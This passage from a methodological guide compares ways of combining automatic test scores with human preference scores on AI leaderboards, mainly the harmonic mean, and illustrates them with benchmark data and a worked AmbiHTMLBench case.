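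The same arithmetic allows trades that organisers may not want. If the system with 0.90 and 0.40 raises P to 0.50, its A can fall to 0.62 before H drops below its original 0.554. On the bakery tests, the failure rate would rise from 10% to 38% with no loss of score. Organisers should check a few such trades before adopting H, and choose another rule if they find the results unacceptable.

### Changing the weights

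The weighted harmonic mean lets organisers give one score more influence:

H_w = 1 / [w/A + (1 − w)/P]

Here w is the weight on A, from 0 to 1, and w = 0.5 gives the ordinary H. With w = 0.75, the system with 0.90 and 0.40 scores 0.686 and overtakes the even system at 0.65. H favours the uneven system only when w is above about 0.69, where the two tie. Under an ordinary weighted average, they would tie at w = 0.5.

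Work on the F-measure usually expresses the weights through a number called β. If P is to count β times as much as A, the formula is

H_β = (1 + β²)AP / (β²A + P)

Because β is squared, setting it to 2 puts 80% of the weight on P, not two thirds. A small gain in P is worth β²(A/P)² times the same gain in A, so β is the ratio P/A at which the two gains are worth the same. With β = 2, developers would gain more from improving P than from improving A by the same amount, until P was twice as high as A.

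Van Rijsbergen's book inverts the corresponding ratio for precision and recall. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) gives his formula as recall divided by precision. Organisers can avoid this confusion by publishing w.

### Scores at or near zero

If either score is 0, H is 0. If both are 0, the formula divides zero by zero, but H should still be 0 because it never exceeds twice the lower score.

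A system with A = 0 and P = 0.60 ties with one that scores zero on both. If zero on the automatic score means total failure, last place is reasonable for both systems. Organisers can order the tied systems by their other score.

Some composite scores raise zeros to a small minimum. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) uses a floor of one billionth before taking a geometric mean. In a harmonic mean, a floor that small would still give a result of practically zero. A larger floor makes the result depend on an arbitrary number. For a system with P = 0.90, replacing a zero A with 0.01 gives an H of 0.02, while replacing it with 0.05 gives 0.09. A floor also makes all values below it indistinguishable, as *VAHBench* (2026) notes about its own.

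Scores slightly above zero can also dominate the result. In Park and Kim's benchmark, the small model Gemma-3-4B scored 0.011 for sticking to correct answers under user pressure. Its other six scores ranged from 0.158 to 0.704, but its harmonic mean was 0.065. Without the lowest score, the mean would have been about 0.31. When one of two scores is close to zero and the other is high, H nearly doubles an error in the low one, so organisers need to measure low scores especially well.

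### Conditions on the scales

Preference scores need a true zero, just as automatic marks do. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) sets out a standard classification of scales that explains why. On a ratio scale, such as length, only the unit is a convention, while on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero is a convention too. Differences are meaningful on an interval scale, but ratios are not. For example, 20 °C is twice 10 °C as a number, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

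The paper compares five temperatures from Paris (2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 °C) with five from Rome (1, 2, 4, 15 and 34 °C). The geometric mean is higher for Paris in Celsius but higher for Rome in Fahrenheit. The harmonic mean also reverses, with Paris at 3.6 and Rome at 2.7 in Celsius, but Paris at 44.0 and Rome at 45.1 in Fahrenheit. The ordinary average is higher for Rome on both scales.

Arena points are an interval scale, because only the differences between them matter. Suppose organisers divide the ratings by 2,000 to bring them into the range of A:

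| System | A | Rating | H with rating/2,000 | H after subtracting 1,000 from each rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 1,400 | 0.747 | 0.320 |
| Y | 0.70 | 1,500 | 0.724 | 0.368 |

Subtracting 1,000 from every rating doesn't change any predictions about votes, but it moves Y ahead of X. Bradley–Terry strengths cause worse problems because some are negative. For example, the formula would divide by zero for a system with A = 0.67 and a strength of −0.67. Converting strengths into win rates removes the arbitrary zero point.

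Some statisticians reject rules of this kind. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* quotes Lord's objection that "the numbers don't remember where they come from", so any arithmetic is allowed. That is true of the arithmetic, but people also use a leaderboard to claim that one system is better than another. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) defends the requirement that such a claim stay true under every permissible change of scale. With Arena points, X is better than Y on one scale and worse on another equally valid one, so a buyer can't use the ranking to choose between them.

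Test scores can also have a false zero. One of Park and Kim's seven tasks asks a model to choose the accurate caption from two, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Reka Edge scored 0.496, no better than chance, but this enters the harmonic mean as about half of a perfect score. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by the remaining range would correct this. For a test with four options, a raw score s becomes (s − 0.25)/0.75, with any negative result set to 0.

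A and P need comparable maximums as well as a true zero, because rescaling only one score implicitly changes the weights in the harmonic mean. For example, if organisers mistakenly divide marks out of 5 by 10, every A is halved and every 1/A doubles. The systems are then ranked as if A had two thirds of the weight.

### When every system passes nearly every test

P has a true zero, at which a system loses every comparison, but the preference scores in a pool always average 0.5 because each comparison produces one win, or two half-wins for a tie. In the earlier three-system example, the scores of 0.68, 0.55 and 0.27 add up to 1.5. Automatic scores have no such constraint, and all of them can approach 1 as systems improve.

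Suppose every system has an A of about 0.95. An average system, with P = 0.5, then has an H of 0.655, which is 0.070 below the arithmetic mean of its A and P. When the tests were harder and the average A was 0.60, this difference was only 0.005 for an average system. It has grown about fifteenfold, although no system has become worse at pleasing people relative to its rivals. A and P differ because A measures success on the tasks, while P measures success against the other systems in the pool.

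Most systems also cannot close this gap. To match an A of 0.95, a system must win 95% of its comparisons. In a pool of 20, at most two systems can do so at once, because top systems also face each other and a win for one is a loss for the other.

H also depends almost entirely on P when the automatic scores are high and close together. When A is 0.95 and P is 0.5, a small gain in P raises H 3.6 times as much as the same gain in A. If the automatic scores range from 0.93 to 0.97 and the preference scores from 0.3 to 0.7, the differences in A change H by about 0.01 and the differences in P change it by about 0.35. The reverse happens on very hard tests. If every A is near 0.10, a small gain in A raises H about 25 times as much as the same gain in P for an average system (P = 0.5), so P has little influence.

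Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, found a similar effect in the F-measure. Its ranking matches the precision ranking when relevant items are extremely rare, and the recall ranking when nearly every item is relevant. To test for balance, they propose checking whether the combined ranking agrees with each score equally often among the pairs that precision and recall put in opposite orders.

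They applied it to about 60 programs that separate moving objects from the background in each of 53 videos. On average, precision and recall ranked 62% of pairs of programs in the same order. For the remaining pairs, the F-measure gave the same order as a balanced ranking 78% of the time on average, but only 52% for the worst video. An average that looks symmetrical can therefore produce a ranking that favours one score. Organisers can check for this by taking the pairs that A and P rank differently and counting how often H matches each.

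### Testing the remedies

Four systems, K, L, M and N, show how well the possible remedies work. All four have high automatic scores, but their preference scores, which average 0.5, rank them in the opposite order.

| Calculation | K | L | M | N | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | K, L, M, N |
| P | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | N, M, L, K |
| Ordinary H | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.697 | 0.765 | N, M, L, K |
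| H with a reference opponent that the average system beats 88% of the time | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.931 | N, M, L, K |
| H with a reference opponent that the average system beats 98% of the time | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.959 | L, K, M, N |
| H with A rescaled so that 0.80 becomes 0 | 0.496 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.650 | N, M, L, K |
| H with A rescaled so that 0.90 becomes 0 | 0.467 | 0.514 | 0.524 | 0.411 | M, L, K, N |
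| H with 97% of the weight on A | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.918 | M, L, K, N |

**A fixed reference opponent.** Organisers can replace P with each system's expected win rate against one older system whose outputs never change. This win rate does not have to average 0.5, so it can rise for everyone as systems improve. The figures in the table convert each P with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the pool as a single average opponent. With a moderately weak reference, the order stays the same but most of the false unevenness disappears. With a very weak one, all the win rates are close to 1, and N falls from first to last. The choice of opponent therefore also affects how much the votes count. A win rate against a single opponent also depends more on that opponent's style than an average over many opponents does.

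Organisers can rescale A between two fixed anchors, one value that counts as 0 and another that counts as 1. This spreads out scores that were bunched together. Unlike rescaling by the best and worst systems in the pool, it doesn't change when a system joins. But raising the lower anchor from 0.80 to 0.90 again drops N from first to last. A lower anchor above zero is legitimate only if a score at that level is worthless in practice, so wanting to see bigger differences between systems doesn't justify one. A bakery might decide that a site that loses one order in five is unusable, which would justify 0.80.

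**Weights.** The method from Piérard and colleagues also works for A and P. For each pair of systems, i and j, that the two scores put in opposite orders, organisers find the β that would make them tie:

β² = (1/A_i − 1/A_j) / (1/P_j − 1/P_i)

The median of these values of β² gives a balanced ranking. For the four systems it is about 0.03, which puts 97% of the weight on A. The resulting order agrees with A on three of the six pairs and with P on the other three. But all four scores lie between 0.918 and 0.930, and differences of 0.01 in A determine rank. With 200 pass/fail tasks, the standard error of an A of 0.95 is about 0.015, so much of this balance could come from noise. The weights also need recalculating whenever the pool changes, which would alter the value of a point after developers had planned around it.

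Of the three remedies, a fixed reference opponent does most to keep scores comparable over time, provided organisers choose it before they see the results and it is strong enough to win a fair share of comparisons. Organisers should choose anchors and weights to reflect what users need, not to make the table look balanced. None of these remedies can recover differences the tests no longer measure, so if nearly every bakery page passes nearly every check, the organisers need harder tasks.

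## Choosing between the harmonic mean and other ways to combine

A harmonic mean is harder to explain than an ordinary average and has stricter requirements for the scales of the scores, so organisers should check whether it would change their ranking. Three benchmark papers published in 2026 report this check on their own results.

### How far rankings move

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on long inputs. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of three category scores: basic operations such as retrieving a passage, applied tasks such as understanding code, and realistic reasoning across long documents. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of prompting a model, combining a score for moral judgement with one for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim) combined seven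 scores for each of 42 models that read images.

| Benchmark | What it ranks | Scores combined | Largest shift between harmonic and ordinary average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ATLAS*, inputs up to 128,000 tokens | 26 models | 3 | 3 places | 0.995 |
| *ATLAS*, inputs up to 1 million tokens | 26 models | 3 | 1 place | 0.997 |
| *ProMoral-Bench* | 10 prompting methods | 2 | 1 place | 0.988 |
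| *PRISM-VLM* | 42 models | 7 | 10 places | 0.972 |

The correlation for *ProMoral-Bench* can be calculated from its published scores. The largest shift is a poor basis for comparing the benchmarks because it depends on the length of the list. An entry in a list of ten can move at most nine places. In *ProMoral-Bench*, a swap between two neighbours lowered the rank correlation below that of *ATLAS*, where one model moved three places. The geometric mean agreed more closely with the harmonic mean than the ordinary average did, with correlations of at least 0.998 in *ATLAS* and 0.992 in *PRISM-VLM*. The ordinary and harmonic averages gave the same leader in every row of the table.

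Huang and colleagues use a model that scores 90, 90 and 30 to show how the harmonic mean marks down uneven scores. They print its harmonic mean as 50.6, but the correct value is 54.0, from 3/(1/90 + 1/90 + 1/30). The ordinary average is 70.

### What makes two systems change places

Switching from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, H, reverses the order of two systems when the leader's scores are more uneven and its score drops by more than the other's, with the difference exceeding its lead. Suppose one bakery system has A = 0.85 and P = 0.55, and another has A = 0.70 and P = 0.66. The first leads by 0.02 on the ordinary average (0.70 to 0.68). Its H is 0.032 below its average, while the second's is less than 0.001 below, so the second leads on H, by 0.679 to 0.668.

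The harmonic mean therefore lowers the rank of a system with uneven scores only if close rivals have more even ones. In *ProMoral-Bench*, a method called Thought Experiment scored 0.136 on moral judgement and 0.647 on refusals. Its ordinary average was 0.392 and its harmonic mean was 0.224, but it ranked ninth either way because the next method up had an ordinary average of 0.541.

Rankings also change little when all the systems' scores are uneven in the same way. On inputs of up to a million tokens, 23 of the 26 models in *ATLAS* scored highest in realistic reasoning, which the benchmark tests only at the documents' original lengths. The harmonic mean lowered every model's score, but no model moved more than one place. On the shorter inputs, the model that moved three places was Kimi-Linear, which scored 63.5 on basic operations but only 29.4 on realistic reasoning. It ranks 21st by the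 ordinary average and 24th by the harmonic mean.

One of the seven scores in *PRISM-VLM* measures how often a model keeps a correct answer when the user challenges it. This score correlates only weakly with each of the other six (at most 0.26) and ranges from 0.011 to 0.890, so some otherwise good models have one very low score.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the model that moved ten places. It kept its correct answers under pressure only 8% of the time, while its other six scores were between 0.37 and 0.84. It ranks 26th by the ordinary average of the seven scores (0.55) and 36th by their harmonic mean (0.31). Gemma-3-4B did even worse under pressure, but its other scores were also low, so it fell only from 40th to 42nd.

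Haiku's fall depends heavily on how the benchmark defines that score. The user challenges each answer up to three times and suggests a specific wrong answer only in the third challenge. A model fails if it changes its answer at any point. When Park and Kim counted only the cases where a model adopted the suggested answer, Haiku's score rose from 0.08 to 0.78. This is an upper bound, because the test stops at the first change, so a model that changed its answer early never received the suggestion. In the dialogues that reached the suggestion, Haiku's score was 0.29. Its harmonic mean would rise from 0.31 to 0.51 with a score of 0.29, or to 0.61 with a score of 0.78. Organisers who adopt a harmonic mean should therefore check most carefully the definition of whichever score tends to be lowest.

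The choice of scores and weights often matters more than the choice of mean. Removing the pressure score from *PRISM-VLM* lowered the rank correlation with the original ranking to 0.887, and removing realistic reasoning from *ATLAS* moved Kimi-Linear from 24th to 18th. When Thomas and colleagues ranked the four models in their study, Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 80% of the weight on moral judgement and last with 80% on refusals.

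### What this means for A and P

None of the three benchmarks includes a human preference score, so they can't show how often the choice of mean matters on a leaderboard that combines A and P. The four coding agents in *3D GameDev Arena* give a small example with both kinds of score:

| Model | Functional score | Preference score | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.647 | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.668 |
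| GPT-6 Astra | 0.594 | 0.692 | 0.643 | 0.639 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.512 | 0.358 | 0.435 | 0.421 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.598 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.361 |

The four agents rank in the same order on the ordinary average and the harmonic mean, H. But GLM leads Kimi by less than 0.01 on the ordinary average and by 0.06 on H, so if Kimi had scored slightly higher, it would have overtaken GLM on the ordinary average but stayed behind on H. Four agents from a preliminary study can't show how common such cases are.

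Organisers can run the same comparison on a pilot round. If the order of systems barely changes, the ordinary average is easier to explain and places fewer requirements on the scales. The harmonic mean may still be worth using because it encourages developers to work on the weaker score. Under an ordinary average, systems may become more uneven over time, and the choice of mean could then affect the order even though it made little difference in the pilot.

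Park and Kim also choose the harmonic mean because it correlates less with basic accuracy than the ordinary average does (0.79 against 0.87), so it adds more to what accuracy already shows. This is weak support on its own, because adding random noise to a score would also lower the correlation. The better argument is that one serious weakness can make a model unsuitable for use, and organisers must decide whether that is true for their users.

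### Milder and harsher penalties

The geometric mean of two scores is √(AP), and it penalises unevenness less than the harmonic mean does. The harshest option is to rank systems by the lower of their two scores. A system with A = 0.90 and P = 0.40 would tie with these perfectly even systems:

| Rule | Both scores of the tied system |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 |
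| Harmonic mean | 0.55 |
| Lower score | 0.40 |

Organisers can use this table to choose a rule by asking a few intended readers which even system would be as useful to them as the uneven one, then finding the row closest to their answers. If most readers choose an even 0.60, the harmonic mean penalises uneven scores more than they would.

If organisers halve every system's automatic score, A, every geometric mean falls by the same factor and the order stays the same, whereas the harmonic mean would give A more weight. The geometric mean is therefore safer when A's maximum is arbitrary, but it still needs A to have a true zero, and it gives 0 to any system with a zero on either score.

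Ranking by the lower score moved one model in *ATLAS* by seven places. This method is easy to explain, but it gives developers no credit for improving the higher score. It also assumes that 0.60 on A and 0.60 on P are equally good, which is hard to justify when A counts passed tests and P counts wins.

### Precedents in AI evaluation

Other AI benchmarks used harmonic means before 2026. *TOFU* (2024) tests whether a language model can forget selected training data without losing other knowledge, and takes the harmonic mean of nine measures of the remaining knowledge. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods of steering a model's output towards a chosen concept. An LLM judge marks each response on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a fluent response that ignores the concept scores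 0.

*SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI's test of short factual questions, uses the F-measure. Recall is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and precision is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. With n questions, a attempts and c correct answers, the F-measure simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + a)

A model that attempts 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 400 right scores 800/1,800, or 0.44. Attempting one more question raises its expected score if the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, c/(n + a), which is 22% here. The formula can therefore reward this model for guesses that are much more likely to be wrong than right.

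These benchmarks, like the three from 2026, combine automatic scores, so they are precedents for the formula but not for pairing an automatic score with a human preference score. The competitions below combined automatic scores with human judgements, but in other ways.

### Letting votes decide and tests break ties

If human preference is the goal, organisers can rank systems by votes and use the automatic score only where the votes are inconclusive. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Video Quality Enhancement for Video Conferencing* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ranked entries this way. The aim was to make people look better on video calls. Human raters made 270,000 side-by-side comparisons on 3,000 test videos, and the organisers used a Bradley–Terry model to convert these into scores. When the difference between two entries was not statistically significant, they ranked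 the two by the automatic score.

That automatic score multiplied the output of a model trained on 315,636 human comparisons by a measure of how closely an entry matched reference versions of computer-generated videos. Teams could use it to track their progress during the competition, when human votes would have taken too long. Jain and colleagues did not rank teams on it, because an entry could differ from the reference and look better. An earlier study with 350,000 comparisons had already surprised them, because viewers preferred Microsoft Teams' automatic colour correction to images experts had edited by hand.

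This rule suits an automatic score that predicts preference, because the score adds evidence about preference where the votes don't decide the order. It is a poor way to include correctness, because a bakery page with a broken order form would still come first if voters clearly preferred its appearance.

The rule can also produce a circular order. Suppose the votes put system R clearly ahead of T but don't clearly separate either from S, and the automatic scores run T, S, R from best to worst. The tie-break puts T above S and S above R, but the votes put R above T. Organisers can avoid this by building groups from the top. The first group contains the leader in the votes and every system that is not clearly worse, and the automatic score sets the order within it. They then repeat the process with the remaining systems. Here R and S form the first group, so the final order is S, R, T.

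### Screening outputs before people judge them

Organisers can also have a machine reject bad outputs so that people judge only the rest. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on video generators. Its benchmark checks whether a generated video shows the accident that a dangerous action, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil, would cause. Human raters normally check that the video keeps the starting scene and shows the action, then rate the outcome.

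In a re-analysis of 5,454 videos, Gemini 3.0 Pro made the first two checks, and the human outcome ratings counted only for videos that passed both. This cut the number of human outcome judgements from 16,362 to 3,567, or by 78%. The order of the six systems stayed the same, but every score fell:

| System | Human scoring | With automatic screening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.500 | 0.388 | −0.112 |
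| Sora 2 | 0.433 | 0.344 | −0.089 |
| Wan2.5 | 0.331 | 0.270 | −0.061 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 0.290 | 0.248 | −0.042 |
| WoW-1 | 0.252 | 0.219 | −0.033 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.241 | 0.210 | −0.031 |

Scores fell because the screen rejected videos that people would have accepted. It passed 1,189 videos, compared with 1,986 under human scoring. The better systems' scores fell more because they had more good videos for it to reject, and Veo's lead over Sora shrank from 0.067 to 0.044. Organisers therefore can't mix screened and unscreened scores. If people had checked all of Sora's videos but a machine had screened Veo's, Sora would have come first, by 0.433 to 0.388.

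The saving in human work is also smaller than it looks, because the count of 16,362 leaves out earlier scoring. Each system had made eight videos per task, and human raters had already scored them all to select the best one. A newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced the largest drop to 0.037, but Lai and colleagues still recommend screening only for sorting videos, not for replacing human scores or separating close rivals.

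Screening is much safer when a program can establish the fault with near certainty, as when a bakery page doesn't open. For less certain checks, organisers should have people review a random sample of the rejected outputs, so they can estimate how many good ones the screen removed and correct the scores.

### Rank points

Rank points avoid the problem of scales by using only each system's place on each score. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a version called the Borda count to select finalists in a competition for music generators. Three automatic metrics measured how closely the music resembled real recordings, how well it matched the text prompt, and how many of the requested features an audio model could detect. On each metric, the best of the 17 systems (16 entries and a baseline) received 16 points, the next 15, and so on down to 0. The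 six entries with the most points advanced, and human ratings determined the final order.

Hsieh and colleagues argue that this discourages teams from concentrating on a single metric. That is only partly true, because adding rank points is equivalent to averaging places, so a high place still makes up for a low one. For example, the leader in the automatic round came first on two metrics but tenth on matching the prompt, for a total of 16 + 7 + 16 = 39. If organisers applied the method to A and P, a system that came first on one and ninth on the other would tie with a system that came fifth on both.

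The human ratings show how much the automatic metrics missed. These two finalists had nearly the same automatic results:

| Entry | Distance from real music (lower is better) | Match with prompt | Features detected | Automatic rank | Human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p05 | 0.514 | 0.306 | 0.800 | 5 | 3.34 |
| p00 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.796 | 6 | 2.01 |

Entry p05 had the highest human rating of all the finalists, although its lead of 0.09 over the winner of the automatic round is too small to mean much with 35 listeners. The gap between p05 and p00 is far too large to be due to chance. Nobody knows whether listeners would have liked an entry that the automatic round eliminated. Including a few randomly chosen eliminated entries in the listening test would have provided some evidence.

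Rank points also change when systems join or leave the pool. Suppose X leads on A and Y leads on P, so they tie with one point each. Then a third system, Z, joins and places last on A and between Y and X on P. Y now has three points and X has two, although neither system has changed. A and P are already on scales with true zeros, so organisers gain little by using rank points, and they lose information about the size of the gaps between systems.

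### A minimum on each score

A threshold suits users who can't accept a system below a certain level. A bakery might require A to be at least 0.80 and then choose the passing system with the highest P. With this rule, unlike with H, an attractive design can't make up for too many broken order forms. However, any reliability beyond the threshold doesn't affect the choice.

A threshold can exclude a system because of a tiny difference in its score. A system with a long-run pass rate of 83% has about an 11% chance of scoring below 80% on a set of 200 pass/fail tests. Organisers can reduce this problem by running more tests on systems near the threshold, or by marking a system as "unclear" when its error range includes the threshold. The minimum for human preference should be a win rate against a fixed reference system, because requiring P to be at least 0.5 would exclude roughly half the systems,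 however good they all were.

Organisers also have to enforce the threshold. The rules of the video conferencing challenge barred entries from the human evaluation if they needed more than 20 billion operations per frame. But the results table lists three entries at more than 100 billion, and one of them, DeepView, was among the highest-scoring. Jain and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

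### Keeping the scores apart

Any single number can hide differences that matter to a buyer. In *PRISM-VLM*, Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini have combined scores within 0.007 of one another, too close to separate statistically. But Qwen kept its correct answers under pressure 89% of the time, compared with 31% for Gemini and 36% for GPT-4.1 mini. For this reason, Park and Kim treat the seven separate scores as the main result and the combined score as a summary.

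Publishing two boards leaves the trade-off to readers, who may know better than the organisers how much a working order form matters. It also avoids having to put the scores on a common scale. But readers who want one recommendation will combine the boards in their own way, and developers will advertise whichever board they lead.

A useful compromise is to list the systems that no other system beats on both scores. Among the four coding agents above, only Sol and Astra qualify, since Sol beats GLM and Kimi on both. This method doesn't require weights or a true zero. But it can be very sensitive to noise. Astra, for example, qualifies only because of its 0.001 lead on preference. The list also becomes less useful as systems specialise, because more of them qualify.

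### A decision guide

Organisers should choose the rule before they see the final scores, because otherwise they could pick the one that favours a particular system. These are the main choices:

| Purpose | Suitable rule | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Find systems that are good at both, when a weakness in one makes strength in the other less useful | Harmonic mean | It needs true zeros and comparable maximums, and magnifies errors in low scores |
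| Do the same when the maximum of A is arbitrary | Geometric mean | The penalty is milder, and the true zeros are still necessary |
| Value a point equally wherever a system gains it | Ordinary average, with weights if needed | A high score can hide a serious weakness |
| Exclude systems that users could not accept | Minimum on each score, then rank by the more important one | Noise can decide which systems qualify |
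| Rank by human preference alone | Votes, with a predictive automatic score to break ties | Correctness counts only as far as voters notice it |
| Save human effort when many outputs are plainly broken | Automatic screening, then human judgement | Wrong rejections lower the scores, most of all for good systems |
| Run a single contest with scores that have no common scale | Rank points | The size of each gap disappears, and new entrants can change the order |
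| Serve readers with different needs | Separate boards | Readers get no overall recommendation |

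## Building and publishing the leaderboard: a worked case

*AmbiHTMLBench* is a good practice case because it reports an objective score and a preference score for the same ten systems without combining them. Each system receives an image of a document page, such as a newspaper page or a datasheet, and writes HTML that should look the same in a browser. The benchmark has 1,115 pages.

### The objective score

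A program opens each result in a browser, matches its text and tables to expert annotations, and calculates three marks from 0 to 1. The text mark falls with the share of characters that would have to change. The layout mark compares the size and position of each block, and its distance and direction from its neighbours. The table mark compares rows and cells on the 263 pages that have tables. The overall score is

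A = (text + layout + 0.3 × tables) / 2.3

GPT 5.6 Sol has marks of 0.6945, 0.8425 and 0.5967, so its A is 0.7461. Scores run from 0, where nothing on the page matches, to 1, an exact copy, and this scale suits the harmonic mean.

Two of the developers' choices are less suitable. They scored only pages that displayed, so failures drop out of the average instead of counting as zero. They also reran pages with low scores and used the new results. This favours systems whose output varies, because it replaces unlucky results but keeps lucky ones. On the preference board, they replaced 54 outputs after reruns, and all ten ranks stayed the same.

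### From 7,722 judgements to 10,000 comparisons

For the preference score, 33 participants saw an original page beside two reconstructions and chose the more faithful reconstruction or declared a tie. Each made 234 judgements, for a total of 7,722 across 1,872 different comparisons. They also judged 198 hidden repeats and gave the same answer 73% of the time. Two participants who judged the same comparison agreed 62% of the time. Even so, removing any one participant left all ten places in the overall ranking unchanged.

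Five LLM judges then gave verdicts on the same comparisons, and the developers fitted a weighted sum of those verdicts to the human votes. The predicted preference for the first system is

0.38 × Gemini 3.1 Pro + 0.16 × GPT 5.6 Terra + 0.14 × GPT 5.6 Sol + 0.10 × Claude Sonnet 5 + 0.09 × Claude Opus 5

Each verdict is 1 if the judge prefers the first system, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the second. The developers applied this stand-in to 10,000 comparisons, the original 1,872 and 8,128 more that no person had judged. A system's average over its 2,000 appearances is its "soft preference". Every pair of systems appeared 222 or 223 times, so soft preference can serve as P.

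To test the stand-in, the developers fitted it to seven eighths of the human data and used it to predict the remaining eighth, repeating this until they had predicted every eighth. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with the human ranking. With ten systems, this means at least one system was two or more places from its human rank.

The formula is also biased against the first system in each comparison. Its weights add up to 0.87, so the first system gets only 0.87 of the win when all five judges prefer it, while the second would get the whole win. The developers acknowledge this asymmetry. Organisers can easily prevent it by subtracting 0.5 from every verdict before fitting the weights, then adding 0.5 to the result.

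The test was also easier than actual use. The developers fitted the weights to the average of four verdicts from each judge, two in each presentation order, but scored the 10,000 comparisons with one verdict in one order. A judge's preference for one position therefore doesn't cancel out within a comparison.

### Judges that are also contestants

All five judges are among the ten ranked systems, and three of them hold the top three places on the preference board. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 43% of the total weight, judges its own pages. This overlap doesn't prove favouritism, since a model that interprets layouts accurately may be good at both judging and rebuilding them. Fitting the weights to human votes also reduces the influence of judges that disagree with people. But each judge has the same weight in every comparison, so the weights can't correct a judge that rates most systems fairly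 but favours its own pages.

For each system, organisers can compare the average predicted preference with the average human preference on the 1,872 comparisons that have both. If the predictions are too high mainly for the judges' own systems, the board favours those systems. PPI can then correct each system's score by the measured error. Organisers can also refit the formula without one company's judges and see whether that company's systems fall.

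Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. In a separate test with a somewhat different formula, two judges predicted the human votes about as well as three, and five did worse than three. A small panel of judges from companies with no entry on the leaderboard would be better, if it predicts human votes well enough. Otherwise, organisers can leave a judge out of comparisons that involve its own company's systems.

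Organisers should also choose the panel on one set of votes and test it on another. In an earlier trial, the benchmark's developers tested four panels of three judges on 320 comparisons. The panel that did best on those came last on the other 1,552.

### The combined table

The developers publish no combined score, so the last two columns below are new calculations from their two boards.

| System | A (objective score) | P (soft preference) | H | Ordinary average |
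|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.7461 | 0.7164 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.8092 | 0.6449 | 0.718 | 0.727 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.7445 | 0.6476 | 0.693 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.7505 | 0.5812 | 0.655 | 0.666 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7732 | 0.5132 | 0.617 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7712 | 0.4951 | 0.603 | 0.633 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7433 | 0.4138 | 0.532 | 0.579 |
| GLM 5V Turbo | 0.7330 | 0.3312 | 0.456 | 0.532 |
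| Grok 4.5 | 0.3504 | 0.4177 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 0.7410 | 0.2388 | 0.361 | 0.490 |

The harmonic mean and the ordinary average rank the first eight systems in the same order but reverse the last two. Grok has low but fairly even scores, while ERNIE has a respectable objective score but the lowest preference score.

H mostly follows the preference board. Apart from Grok, the objective scores lie between 0.73 and 0.81, while the preference scores range from 0.24 to 0.72. The two boards order 14 pairs of systems differently, and H matches the preference board on 11 of them.

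Sol's lead over Gemini is 0.013. It would disappear if the judges had overstated Sol's preference score by 0.025, so even slight favouritism could decide first place. Five newer systems have objective scores but no preference scores, so they can't appear in the table. Claude Opus 5.5, second on the objective board with 0.8048, would need a preference score of about 0.67 to match Sol.

The developers keep the automatic and human leaderboards separate because people see a page as a whole. Errors in wording, structure and display interact, and no single automatic score captures their combined effect. On one page, Claude Opus 5 kept the original wording but lost the red emphasis, while Sol kept the emphasis but changed "technological content" to "comprehensive content". Opus won on the objective measures, but four of the five judges preferred Sol.

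This is a good argument against using the objective score to predict preference, but a weaker one against H, because H takes preference as a separate input. The developers also told the LLM judges to give barely noticeable character errors little or no weight, so the text mark adds information that P lacks. Separate boards make more sense when readers' needs differ, since someone who archives contracts can't accept a changed word but someone who reuses page designs might.

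### How one weak entrant can change the leader

Some leaderboards rescale each score so that the worst system in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This is called min-max rescaling. The rescaled scores depend on which systems are included, even though giving both scores the same range looks fair. The next table shows the results for all ten systems, then for the nine without Grok. The preference scores stay the same in both cases to isolate the effect of rescaling.

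| System | H from original scores | H after rescaling, with Grok | H after rescaling, without Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.731 | 0.926 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.718 | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.693 | 0.857 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.655 | 0.787 | 0.348 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.617 | 0.708 | 0.550 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.603 | 0.677 | 0.518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.532 | 0.513 | 0.197 |
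| GLM 5V Turbo | 0.456 | 0.314 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.381 | 0 | – |
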